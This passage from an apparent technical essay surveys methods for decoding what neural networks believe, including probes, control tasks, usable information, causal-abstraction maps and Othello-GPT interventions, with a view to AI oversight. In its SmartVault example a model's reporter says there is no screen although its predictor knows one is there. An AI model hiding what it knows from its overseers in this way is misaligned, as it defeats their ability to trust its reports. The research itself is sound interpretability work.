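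The same thing could happen with beliefs. Suppose a network represents how strongly people would object to an action, and a probe tests whether the network believes the action is illegal. The probe may do well, because people tend to object to illegal actions. But a report that the network believes an action is illegal would still replace what the network represents with a related concept from the decoder.

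### Why the amount of information cannot be the test

A tempting way to make the criterion precise is to measure how much information the activation contains about the conclusion. The standard measure is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average. If *T* is the property of interest, *R* is the activation and H stands for uncertainty in bits, then

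I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*).

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed why this measure cannot serve this purpose. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem, states that I(*T*; *R*) ≥ I(*T*; c(*R*)) for any function c, so processing can lose information about *T* but never add any. A network computes its activations from its input, so they contain no more information about any property than the input does. If no two inputs ever produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the input from the activations, and the two contain exactly the same amount of information about any property. The researchers consider this assumption mild for language models, because activations can take a continuous range of values and two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to produce the same ones.

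In the SmartVault, then, the camera footage and the list of actions already contain all the information about the diamond that the predictor's activations contain. A criterion based on the amount of information would attribute all of the predictor's knowledge to a video file. It would also fail to distinguish A from C, because the three contents together already contain the information that Ana opened the door.

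Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers who want to measure information should use the most powerful probe available, because any probe's performance gives a lower bound on the mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, a probe that finds grammatical structure in an activation is no different from one that has learned to work out the grammar for itself. This is correct about information, but it abandons the distinction between the system's inferences and the decoder's.

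Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show why the distinction is worth keeping. They trained strong probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model, or simple word vectors that ignore context. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information as the word vectors. But in six of the languages, the probes extracted slightly less from BERT, because limited training data kept them from extracting all the information it contained. They therefore urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. They add that the size of a probe is a poor definition, since even a single hidden layer can compute practically any function if it has enough units.

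### Measuring how easy the conclusion is to extract

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy is due to the probe itself. Its main example is a probe that labels each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The paper compares this with a control task, in which each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "quickly" as a noun. No language model can have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

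A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one large hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe could therefore have matched the linear probe on the real task while relying much less on ELMo's representations. Shrinking its hidden layer raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy on the real task.

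The probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural name, and the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected one sign that the word was plural and another that it was part of a name, then combined the two itself. If so, the probe computed the conclusion from information in ELMo, as happens with Network C. Pimentel and colleagues interpret the same errors differently. More complex probes make fewer mistakes overall, so they think the remedy is a better probe. They also see no reason to penalize memorization, since so much of knowing a language is memorization.

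Random labels are also a less neutral baseline than they appear. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on them, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but another test indicated the opposite. Because of this conflict, the researchers questioned whether success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure effort more directly. In their setup, Alice has the correct labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. A label at 50% takes 1 bit, and a label at 99% takes about 0.014 bits. But Bob does not start with the probe, so the message must also include the bits he needs to obtain it.

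Alice can include a description of the probe's weights in her message. Alternatively, she can send the labels in growing batches. After each batch, she and the receiver train the same probe on everything sent so far, and she uses it to compress the next batch. The message is short when the conclusion is easy to read from the activations, because a simple probe can learn it from a few examples. The message is longer when the probe has to compute the conclusion itself, even if the probe eventually becomes just as accurate.

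On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on real parts of speech and 91.9% accurate on random labels. The message lengths were much further apart, at 85 and 470 kilobits. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), but their message was still longer (267 kilobits against 163).

A more general definition comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They begin with an observer who can use only certain predictors, which together form a family *V*. Let Hᵥ(*Y* | *X*) be the lowest average cost, in bits, that any predictor in *V* achieves when it predicts *Y* from *X*, and let Hᵥ(*Y*) be the lowest cost without *X*. The usable information is the difference:

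Iᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = Hᵥ(*Y*) − Hᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

This equals ordinary mutual information if *V* contains every possible function, but it can be much smaller for a limited observer. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original text, but a reader who cannot break the code can use almost none of it. Decryption makes that information usable. Computation can therefore create usable information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for it.

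To apply this criterion, one can measure how much usable information about the conclusion a simple family of probes, *V*, can extract from the system's input and from its activations. If the activations yield more, the system's processing has made the conclusion easier to extract. The video file from the SmartVault would show no increase, since nothing has processed it. The result depends on the choice of *V*, which is why *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative".

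Control tasks remain the usual check on probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the answer to the worry that a probe's accuracy reflects the probe's own capacity. Researchers now adapt the controls to the shortcuts a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

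All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random labels for each word would not have tested for this shortcut, so a control is informative only if researchers correctly guess what else the probe might be using.

### Two bits and one conclusion

A small example shows how these measures can differ. A staircase light has one switch at the bottom and another at the top, and it is on when exactly one switch is up. A system stores the positions of the switches as two bits, *a* and *b*, where 1 means up. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the other. Together they determine whether the light is on, so the system has the full 1 bit of information about the light.

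A linear threshold probe answers "on" if w₁*a* + w₂*b* is greater than some threshold *t*. The threshold must be at least 0 for the probe to be right when both switches are down, and w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than *t* for it to be right when only one switch is up. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* isn't negative, so the probe wrongly answers "on" when both switches are up. It can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%.

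Logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability, extracts no usable information. Giving more weight to *a* improves the prediction when *b* is 0 and worsens it equally when *b* is 1, so training leaves both weights at zero and the probe outputs 50% every time. With weights like the threshold probe's, it could favour the right answer in three cases, but its mistake in the fourth would add more bits of loss than the other three removed. A probe with two hidden units can get all four cases right. One unit detects that at least one switch is up, the other detects that both are, and the probe answers "on" when the first is active and the second is not.

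Now suppose that the system adds a unit that holds the answer. A linear probe can read that unit and ignore the rest.

| Measure | System stores *a* and *b* | System also stores the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Accuracy of a linear threshold probe | 75% | 100% |
| Usable information for logistic regression | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Accuracy of a probe with a small hidden layer | 100% | 100% |

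Neither result shows whether the system believes the light is on. The hidden-layer probe would score perfectly whether or not the system had worked out the answer, because the probe can compute the answer from the two bits itself. With different weights, it could compute any other yes-or-no function of them. The linear probe's 75% shows that a linear probe cannot fully read the answer from this layer, but a later layer may still combine the bits, much as Network B combines its contents when a task requires it.

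The linear probe's perfect score on the enlarged system is better evidence, because the system did the combining. But the system does not rely on the answer if no later layer uses the extra unit, and researchers would have to intervene on the unit to find out whether any does.

Linear probes can also compute some conclusions themselves, rather than only reading them from the system. For example, a linear probe can always tell whether both switches are up by checking whether *a* + *b* is greater than 1.5, although no unit in the system stores that conclusion. A linear threshold can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two bits. The inference about Ana is just as easy. If Network C has one unit for each of its three contents, a linear probe can report that Ana opened the door by checking that all three are active. The simplest probe in common use would then overreach on C, and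 its high selectivity on other tasks would not reveal the error.

### The waterfall that plays chess

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, offers another version of the criterion. This version comes from a dispute about whether a computation has any meaning apart from an observer. Philosophers including Hilary Putnam and John Searle have argued that almost any physical object can count as running almost any program. For example, the laws of physics turn each of *n* possible starting states of a waterfall into a different final state. With the right labels, these changes can match any rule that assigns each number from 1 to *n* a different number from the same range, such as a rule that describes the steps of a chess program. We number the starting states from 1 to *n* and label each final state with the number that the rule assigns to its starting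 state. Under these labels, the waterfall appears to play chess.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, replies that anyone using the waterfall to choose a move would have to convert the chess position into a starting state, let the water fall, and convert the final state into a move. Any practical procedure for these conversions would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself. He conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is another that plays equally well without one, using similar time and memory. If he is right, the waterfall objectively contributes nothing to the chess.

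Complexity theorists deal with translations like this when they define the hardest problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time. A problem is one of the hardest if every other such problem can be translated into it. But if the translation may itself take a reasonable time, the translator can simply solve the original problem, and every problem would count as hardest. So complexity theorists limit the translator, commonly by allowing it only a very small working memory. Aaronson applies this lesson to philosophy, arguing that a claim that two computations are equivalent has content only if a translator too weak to perform either of them can show the equivalence.

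For decoders, this suggests removing the system and seeing what the decoder can still do. The report on Network D clearly fails this test, because the decoder would name Ana based on her habits whatever D contained. Network C is a harder case because it supplies information about keys and travel that the decoder would otherwise lack. A better test is to replace C with a written list of its three contents. If the decoder reaches "Ana" just as easily from the list, it did not need C to draw the conclusion.

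The decoder's report about Network A is true, but it isn't evidence that A computed the conclusion, because the comparison gives the same result for A. Only a decoder too weak to combine the three contents itself can provide that evidence, by finding the conclusion in A but not in C.

Complexity theory is less help in deciding how weak a decoder must be to be unable to draw the conclusion itself. Its results describe how the computation a problem requires grows with its size, and they explain well why a translator should not be able to play chess. But combining three short statements takes almost no computation, so nearly any decoder that can produce an English sentence can do it.

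### Maps that can match anything

Researchers can also try to determine what a system computes by changing its activations. In causal abstraction, they compare a network with an algorithm that might describe it. The algorithm is a good description if changing one of its steps has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. To find that part, they train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activation so that separate portions represent separate steps. They then replace one portion with the same portion from a different input's activation, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding change. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

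The alignment map is a kind of decoder, and the waterfall problem returns. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task matches any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
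- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption, that no layer loses information, allows a sufficiently complicated map to work out the original input from the activation. The third, that every output is reachable from every layer, allows the map to then select an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, just as the labels carry out the computation attributed to the waterfall.

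Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable but not universally true. For example, some network designs make certain outputs unreachable. The argument that layers lose no information also assumes exact numbers, whereas computers store numbers with limited precision. Finally, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

Their experiments show that training can find such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Ana and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ana". The algorithm chooses between the names using the order in which they appear. With a powerful non-linear map, the algorithm matched language models perfectly even when their internal settings were random and they could not do the task. The researchers could also align it with two small, fully trained models that had not learned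 the task. An interventional test with an unrestricted map can therefore indicate that a network runs an algorithm when it does not.

Other results from the same experiments are more encouraging. The map did badly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A map that captures a real step in the network's processing should work with new names, so testing with them is a useful check. Simpler maps also began to work as the largest model learned the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model, and their success roughly tracked the model's. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear maps, but acknowledge that they cannot formally justify this. In some cases even a linear map scored higher than the model, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task.

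*Parasite Features* (2026) later confirmed that linear maps can mislead, by proving conditions under which they link features that have no causal connection in the network and so imitate a variable that researchers were looking for. In one task, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The most restricted maps failed to find meaningful representations in harder tasks, while more flexible ones were more likely to find such spurious pathways.

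### What a limit on the decoder assumes

A decoder without limits can find any conclusion in almost any system, so some limit seems unavoidable. But each limit is also a guess about how the system encodes information. A linear probe will find a belief only if the network stores it in a linear form, which is not guaranteed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them in a clearly non-linear way. It could cite no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though some features of such models need several dimensions. That is a reason to try linear probes first, but researchers will mostly find linear representations if they mostly use linear tools.

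In a language model trained on records of the board game Othello, the success of linear probes depended on how researchers described the pieces. Early probes for whether each square held a black or a white piece worked well only if they were non-linear. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes succeeded if they were trained to detect whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. A piece is black if it belongs to the player to move and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. This has the same structure as the staircase light (with "on" and "off" reversed), so a linear probe cannot compute the colour from those two facts. The network had represented the board all along, but it encoded each piece relative to the player to move, which the first researchers had not thought to test.

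Weak decoders therefore miss real beliefs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that non-linear probes recover the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages, and concludes that a linear probe's failure does not show that the structure is absent. In a safety setting, missing a belief could be worse than overreach. If the SmartVault's predictor stored the diamond's location in a form that a linear probe could not read, the probe would detect no belief that the diamond was gone, and the owner might conclude that it was safe.

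Researchers need not guess if they know how a system encodes its contents. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes representations that pair each item with a role, such as a word with its place as the subject of a sentence. Researchers can use such a description to construct a linear probe directly from the encoding scheme instead of training it on labelled examples, so the probe has no opportunity to learn the task from the labels. But they must know the encoding in advance, and nobody knows it for most of the beliefs that an overseer might care about.

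The criterion also has trouble with Network B. Until a task requires B to work out who opened the door, a decoder too weak to reason won't find the answer in either B or C. Requiring the system to have already made the inference would rule out most of the decoder's errors, but also most implicit beliefs. Allowing the decoder to make any inference the system *would* make lets B's implicit belief count, but activations recorded when B has no such task may not reveal what it would infer.

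One could try to match the decoder's computational power to that of the parts of the system that read the activation. The later layers of a language model contain small networks with hidden units of their own, which can work out whether the staircase light is on. A linear probe is less powerful than these networks, while a probe with a hidden layer can be about as powerful as one of them. This comparison shows what a later layer could compute if it had suitable weights. But the probe's weights come from training on the researchers' labels, and the system's later layers may have learned to do something else with the same activation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) warns that a model need not rely on a feature that a probe can decode, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports direct evidence of this. Disabling the components on which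 only the probe depended made the probe's score collapse but hardly changed the model's output.

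## Does the system itself draw and use the conclusion?

A system can draw a conclusion without using it, as the staircase system would if no later layer read the unit that stores whether the light is on. The criterion of use excludes such cases by counting an inferred belief as the system's own only if it affects what the system does.

This criterion also suits Network B better than limiting the decoder does. A weak decoder finds no answer in B before a task requires one, but when B has to send a reminder, it infers the answer and acts on it, which Network C never does.

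### Signs that a model knows something

Christiano and colleagues give no formal definition of knowledge, but an appendix to their report lists signs that together strongly suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. The model has to understand the question, and its answer has to be plainly wrong. The question also has to be unambiguously about something in the world, such as the diamond, whose effects people can observe and roughly understand.

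The other signs concern the model's computation:

- The fact matters to the model's task, so the best output would be different if the fact were different.
- Some feature of the computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation is causally responsible for the model's lower loss.
- On the input in question, and because of the same feature, the model's output gets a much lower loss than it would if the answer it gave were the better one.

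Suppose the SmartVault's predictor has a feature that activates whenever someone puts a screen in front of the camera. The predictor then leaves out the shadows that people in the room would normally cast, and its predicted footage is correct. Without the screen, the same footage would be badly wrong. The predictor therefore shows the signs of knowing about the screen, even if its reporter answers that there is none. The signs can apply to inferred beliefs, because the feature need not be a stored sentence and may exist only while the predictor is processing the footage.

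C's three stored contents jointly track who opened the door, but C doesn't perform any task better as a result. Each content may still help with some other task, such as ordering replacement keys, so the causal condition has to apply to the conclusion and not just to the premises.

It also matters whether the feature is helping on the particular input. Suppose B usually reminds the person who opened the door, but today sends the same reminder to everyone. That output would work just as well if Ben had opened the door, so it is no evidence that B has inferred today that Ana opened it.

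Christiano and colleagues do not claim that these signs are necessary for knowledge, and they allow that a model could show all of them without knowing the better answer. They leave such cases to human judgment. This is reasonable for their purpose of finding situations where a proposed training method clearly fails, but a decoder also has to output something in the unclear situations.

### Information, use and the possibility of error

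Philosophers of cognitive science have looked for more general conditions. Like the critics of the decoder's dictum, they mostly agree that a state must do more than carry information about something to represent it. In the sense of representation that *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) investigates, the system's later operations must also be sensitive to what the state is about.

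In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. To illustrate the third condition, Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher explains the error by saying the model took "waltzes" to be a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the model has a state that can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

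Measures of how much information an internal state carries cannot account for the possibility that the state is mistaken. *Use and usability* (2026) considers a person wearing prisms that shift the visual field, who at first reaches to the left for objects on the right. The person's internal states still carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so the amount of information gives no reason to call any of them mistaken. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* adds that an error must be an error by the system's own standard, not only by the interpreter's.

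When a belief is inferred, considering how it could be wrong helps establish whether the network or the decoder drew the conclusion. Suppose Carla borrowed Ana's key and opened the door. Network A still concludes that Ana opened it, and sends Ana an undeserved reminder. A is mistaken, but a decoder that reports "The network believes that Ana opened the door" is right about A. If the decoder outputs the same sentence about Network D, only the decoder is mistaken, and nothing D does will reflect the mistake.

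Harding proposes testing for use by reducing the information that an activation carries about a property, leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the system performs its task worse. Because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activation, the change has to make every successful probe that might read it as they do less certain about the property. Harding suggests preferring linear probes and small ones, but treats both preferences as open to revision.

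This test is hard to apply to inferred beliefs. A linear probe can compute "Ana" from C's three contents, so researchers can't stop all such probes from recovering "Ana" without damaging at least one of those contents. If C then orders the wrong number of keys, the drop in performance may look like evidence that C had been using the conclusion. Harding's requirement to leave everything else unchanged ought to prevent this mistake, but C has no separate content about Ana opening the door that researchers could remove. They have to test C on a task that needs the conclusion, such as sending the reminder.

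Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a similar account without a separate condition for misrepresentation. On this account, a state represents X if it carries information about X, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to X, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printer's factory, but it does not represent the ink for a person navigating by it, because nothing that person does depends on the ink.

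Yetman requires behaviour to be robust, but it need not be successful. Someone who always holds a map the wrong way round will get lost, but they are still using the map. Similarly, a network might infer that Ana opened the door and then, because of a fault in its mailing step, always remind the wrong person. Its reminders would depend on the conclusion even though they never reached Ana. Yetman takes no position on whether such representations are beliefs.

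### Conditions for belief in particular

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, address belief by looking for an internal marker that a language model uses to tag claims as true or false and then to decide what to output. They propose that such a marker is more belief-like the better it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They consider a separate condition for misrepresentation redundant, since a model that tags claims as true or false can tag one wrongly.

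| Condition | Proposed by | What it would require of the inferred belief that Ana opened the door |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Harding | The activations reliably differ depending on who opened the door |
| Misrepresentation | Harding | The network can wrongly conclude that it was Ana |
| Accuracy | Herrmann and Levinstein | Such conclusions are mostly true where the network should be able to reach them |
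| Coherence | Herrmann and Levinstein | The network rejects "Ana did not open the door" and accepts rewordings of the original |
| Uniformity | Herrmann and Levinstein | The network marks this conclusion as true in the same way as other truths |
| Use | Both | What the network does depends on the conclusion |

Accuracy is the natural place to start, because true beliefs should partly explain why a model performs well. But researchers have to measure it on questions they expect the model to answer correctly. They can check whether a stored fact was common in the training text. For an inferred fact, they would need to know which inferences the model can make, which is what they are trying to find out.

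Many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, also coincide with truth on any usable set of test sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that had distinguished true from false sentences with high accuracy on a test set without negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France," accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes' outputs did not reflect even one of the simplest inferences, from the truth of a sentence to the falsity of its negation.

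Requiring coherence creates a difficulty when some beliefs are implicit, even though it seems to rule out such failures. C stores three contents and has no view about the conclusion that follows from them. An accurate report on C would omit that conclusion, but a decoder could look more coherent by adding it. Researchers have used a form of coherence to train probes, and Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile because many properties besides belief are coherent in the same way. If training rewards a decoder for coherent reports, their coherence may come from the decoder rather than the system.

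Uniformity is useful because if a system marks inferred conclusions the same way as stored facts, researchers can train a probe on facts they can check and use it on conclusions they cannot check. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity in language models, where the direction that indicates truth seemed to differ even between closely related types of statement. They also cite a finding that probes work better at later layers for more complex combinations of statements. That would make sense if a model evaluated the parts before combining them, and it suggests looking for a conclusion at a later layer than its premises.

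### Changing a square on the Othello board

The clearest demonstration of use comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips it to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. It learned to predict the next move from only the names of the squares played so far, in order.

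The model's input never includes the board. To determine the colour of a disc, the model has to work out the effect of every flip since the start of the game, so if it represents the position, it must infer it. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues removed from the training data all games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

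Non-linear probes could identify the contents of a square with an error rate as low as 1.7%, but the probes might have been working out the position themselves. To find out whether the model used it, the researchers intervened as follows:

1. They gave the model part of a game and used a probe to read the position from its activations. Suppose the disc on square E6 was white.
2. They adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe identified the disc on E6 as black.
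3. They let the model compute its next layer from the altered activation, made the same change there, and continued in this way to the final layer.
4. They compared the moves that the model now considered most likely with the moves that would be legal if E6 were black.

In 1,000 such tests, the model's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Its unaltered predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the edited board. Another 1,000 tests used edited boards that no legal game could produce, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the unaltered predictions. In these tests, the edit cannot have worked by making the model act as if it had been given a different legal game.

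*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the experiment to one on a crow that calls out legal moves during a game. Someone rearranges the position the crow appears to rely on, and the crow's next call is legal in the new position but not in the old one.

The edits in the third step had to continue through the later layers because the model tends to undo them. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc to its original colour, presumably using information the edit had not changed. A researcher who edited only one layer and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the model did not use the position.

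Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, achieved the same effect with a simpler method. They added a fixed list of numbers to the activation at each layer, which pushed a square from "opponent's disc" towards "own disc." This gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. They also erased discs from the model's board, with an average of 0.02 errors.

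*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves, but the model does not always follow this order. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the whole board was first correct with the layer at which the predicted moves were first correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct first, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler rules may suffice by then, since most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves.

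Yet editing the board still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The model apparently has more than one way of finding legal moves, and the board can affect its output even when another method would have been enough. A decoder could correctly report that the model represents the board and can use it, but would need further evidence to report that the board was the reason for a particular late move. Chalmers wants a reason log to record this kind of link.

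### When an edit creates its own effect

An intervention shows what a system does after someone has changed it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this behavior can differ from what the system does normally. An edit may activate a dormant pathway, a route through the network that could change the output but normally carries no signal.

A network with three hidden units shows how this happens. It copies its input to the first and third units, while the second is always 0. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first has no effect. For an input of 1, the units are 1, 0 and 1, and the output is 1. For an input of 5, they are 5, 0 and 5, and the output is 5.

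Suppose a researcher suspects that the network represents its input as the sum of the first two units. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 but sets that sum to 5, its value in the other run, without changing the difference between the two units. The first unit becomes 3 and the second becomes 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1, or 5, as the researcher predicted. But the network normally uses neither unit. The sum correlates with the input because of the first unit, and editing the sum changes the output because it changes the second.

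Makelov and colleagues found the same phenomenon in the language model GPT-2 when it completed sentences like "Ben gave it to" with the right name. Editing one direction in a layer's activations appeared to control which name the model favoured, although earlier research had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also linked the phenomenon to methods for editing facts in a model's weights. Such an edit can make a model state a new fact by activating a dormant pathway, even if the edited weights did not store the old fact.

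In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the researchers behind this kind of intervention object to calling these effects illusions. They consider the effects facts about how networks distribute information over many units, which interpretability methods ought to discover. They also argue that the proposed test for illusions rejects good explanations.

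The test removes the part of an edit that has no effect on later layers and checks whether the rest still has the intended effect. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal, and setting it from 1 to 5 changes the output to 5. But part of this edit also lies in a direction that has no effect on the output, because a rise in the third unit can cancel out a fall in the second. Without that part, the output reaches only 1.8, so the test would wrongly classify the third unit as an illusion.

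Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The model performed the task correctly 91.6% of the time, but the edits to these layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured the change in the gap between the model's scores for the two names. That gap can narrow considerably without changing which name scores higher.

The reply shows that this test is unreliable, but it doesn't remove the problem for decoding. A decoder should describe the unedited system, and the unedited three-unit network does not use its second unit. Holding the first or second unit at 0 during ordinary runs changes nothing, while holding the third at 0 makes every output 0. This check can miss a component that a network does use, because some networks have backup components that take over when another stops working. It is therefore best to combine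 edits with removals and compare both with what researchers already know about the circuit.

### Telling the networks apart

Researchers can use the same methods to distinguish Networks A, B and C if they know where each one stores its contents. They can replace the premise "Ben is abroad" with "Ana is abroad" and see who receives the reminder about the door. If a network stores the conclusion, they can edit that too.

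| Edit | A reminds | B reminds | C reminds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ana | Ana | Nobody |
| Change the premise before the door opens | Ben | Ben | Nobody |
| Change the premise after the door opens but before the reminder is due | Ana, unless A revises its conclusion | Ben | Nobody |
| Change only the stored conclusion to "Ben opened the door" | Ben, unless A infers the original answer again | No edit possible | No edit possible |

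Replacing the premise is more informative than deleting it. A clumsy deletion might break the part of B that sends reminders, and Ana would then receive nothing whether or not B had been reasoning about her. If B sends a reminder to Ben after the premise is replaced, that is hard to explain as damage. The Othello results are persuasive for the same reason. The edited model predicted the moves that were legal on the new board, rather than just making more mistakes.

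The edits also reveal a shortcut. A network that always reminds whoever uses the door most would remind Ana before any edit, as A and B do. It would still remind her after the premise changed, so its reminder does not depend on any inference about keys and travel.

One could avoid artificial activations by telling the networks that Ana is abroad and Ben is not. This is less likely to trigger dormant pathways, but it tests a different ability. A network might reason well about a message it has just received and still fail to combine contents it already stores, and in language models this difference is very large.

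### Do language models draw the consequences?

Testing whether a system uses a belief is harder in a language model than in Othello-GPT, because what the model does with a belief also depends on its goals, which are mostly unknown. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest starting with cases where the effect is predictable. Suppose a model advises someone who is going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend the newspaper, this is evidence that the advice depends on the belief.

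In the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated features representing Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The model had therefore inferred the state without stating it, and used it to choose the city. The researchers also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the answer did not depend only on this inference.

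Other experiments have found inferences that models fail to make. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that a fictional person had directed a fictional film. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, its accuracy on the same task was about zero, and it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

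GPT-4 showed the same asymmetry with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Yet models could easily reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt. If a decoder had read "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" in GPT-4's activations during a question about Cruise, that would not have been a good reason to predict that GPT-4 could answer "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" in a separate conversation.

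Combining separately learned facts can be just as difficult. Mikita Balesni, Tomasz Korbak and Owain Evans trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born. When the two facts came from separate training documents, the models did no better than chance at naming the spouse's birthplace without writing out their reasoning. They succeeded when they could write it out, or when both facts appeared in the same document or prompt. A 2025 version of the research, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that models could often combine an invented fact with one learned in their original training, but still failed with two invented facts.

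Whether a model combines facts it knows also depends on the subject matter. In 2024 Sohee Yang and colleagues tested models on two-step questions whose separate steps they could answer, after removing questions that a model could guess from familiar word associations. Without written reasoning, the best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the unstated middle step was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. Researchers decoding the beliefs of even a single model therefore cannot measure its two-step ability once and assume that it is the same for every subject.

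### Edited, implanted and scattered facts

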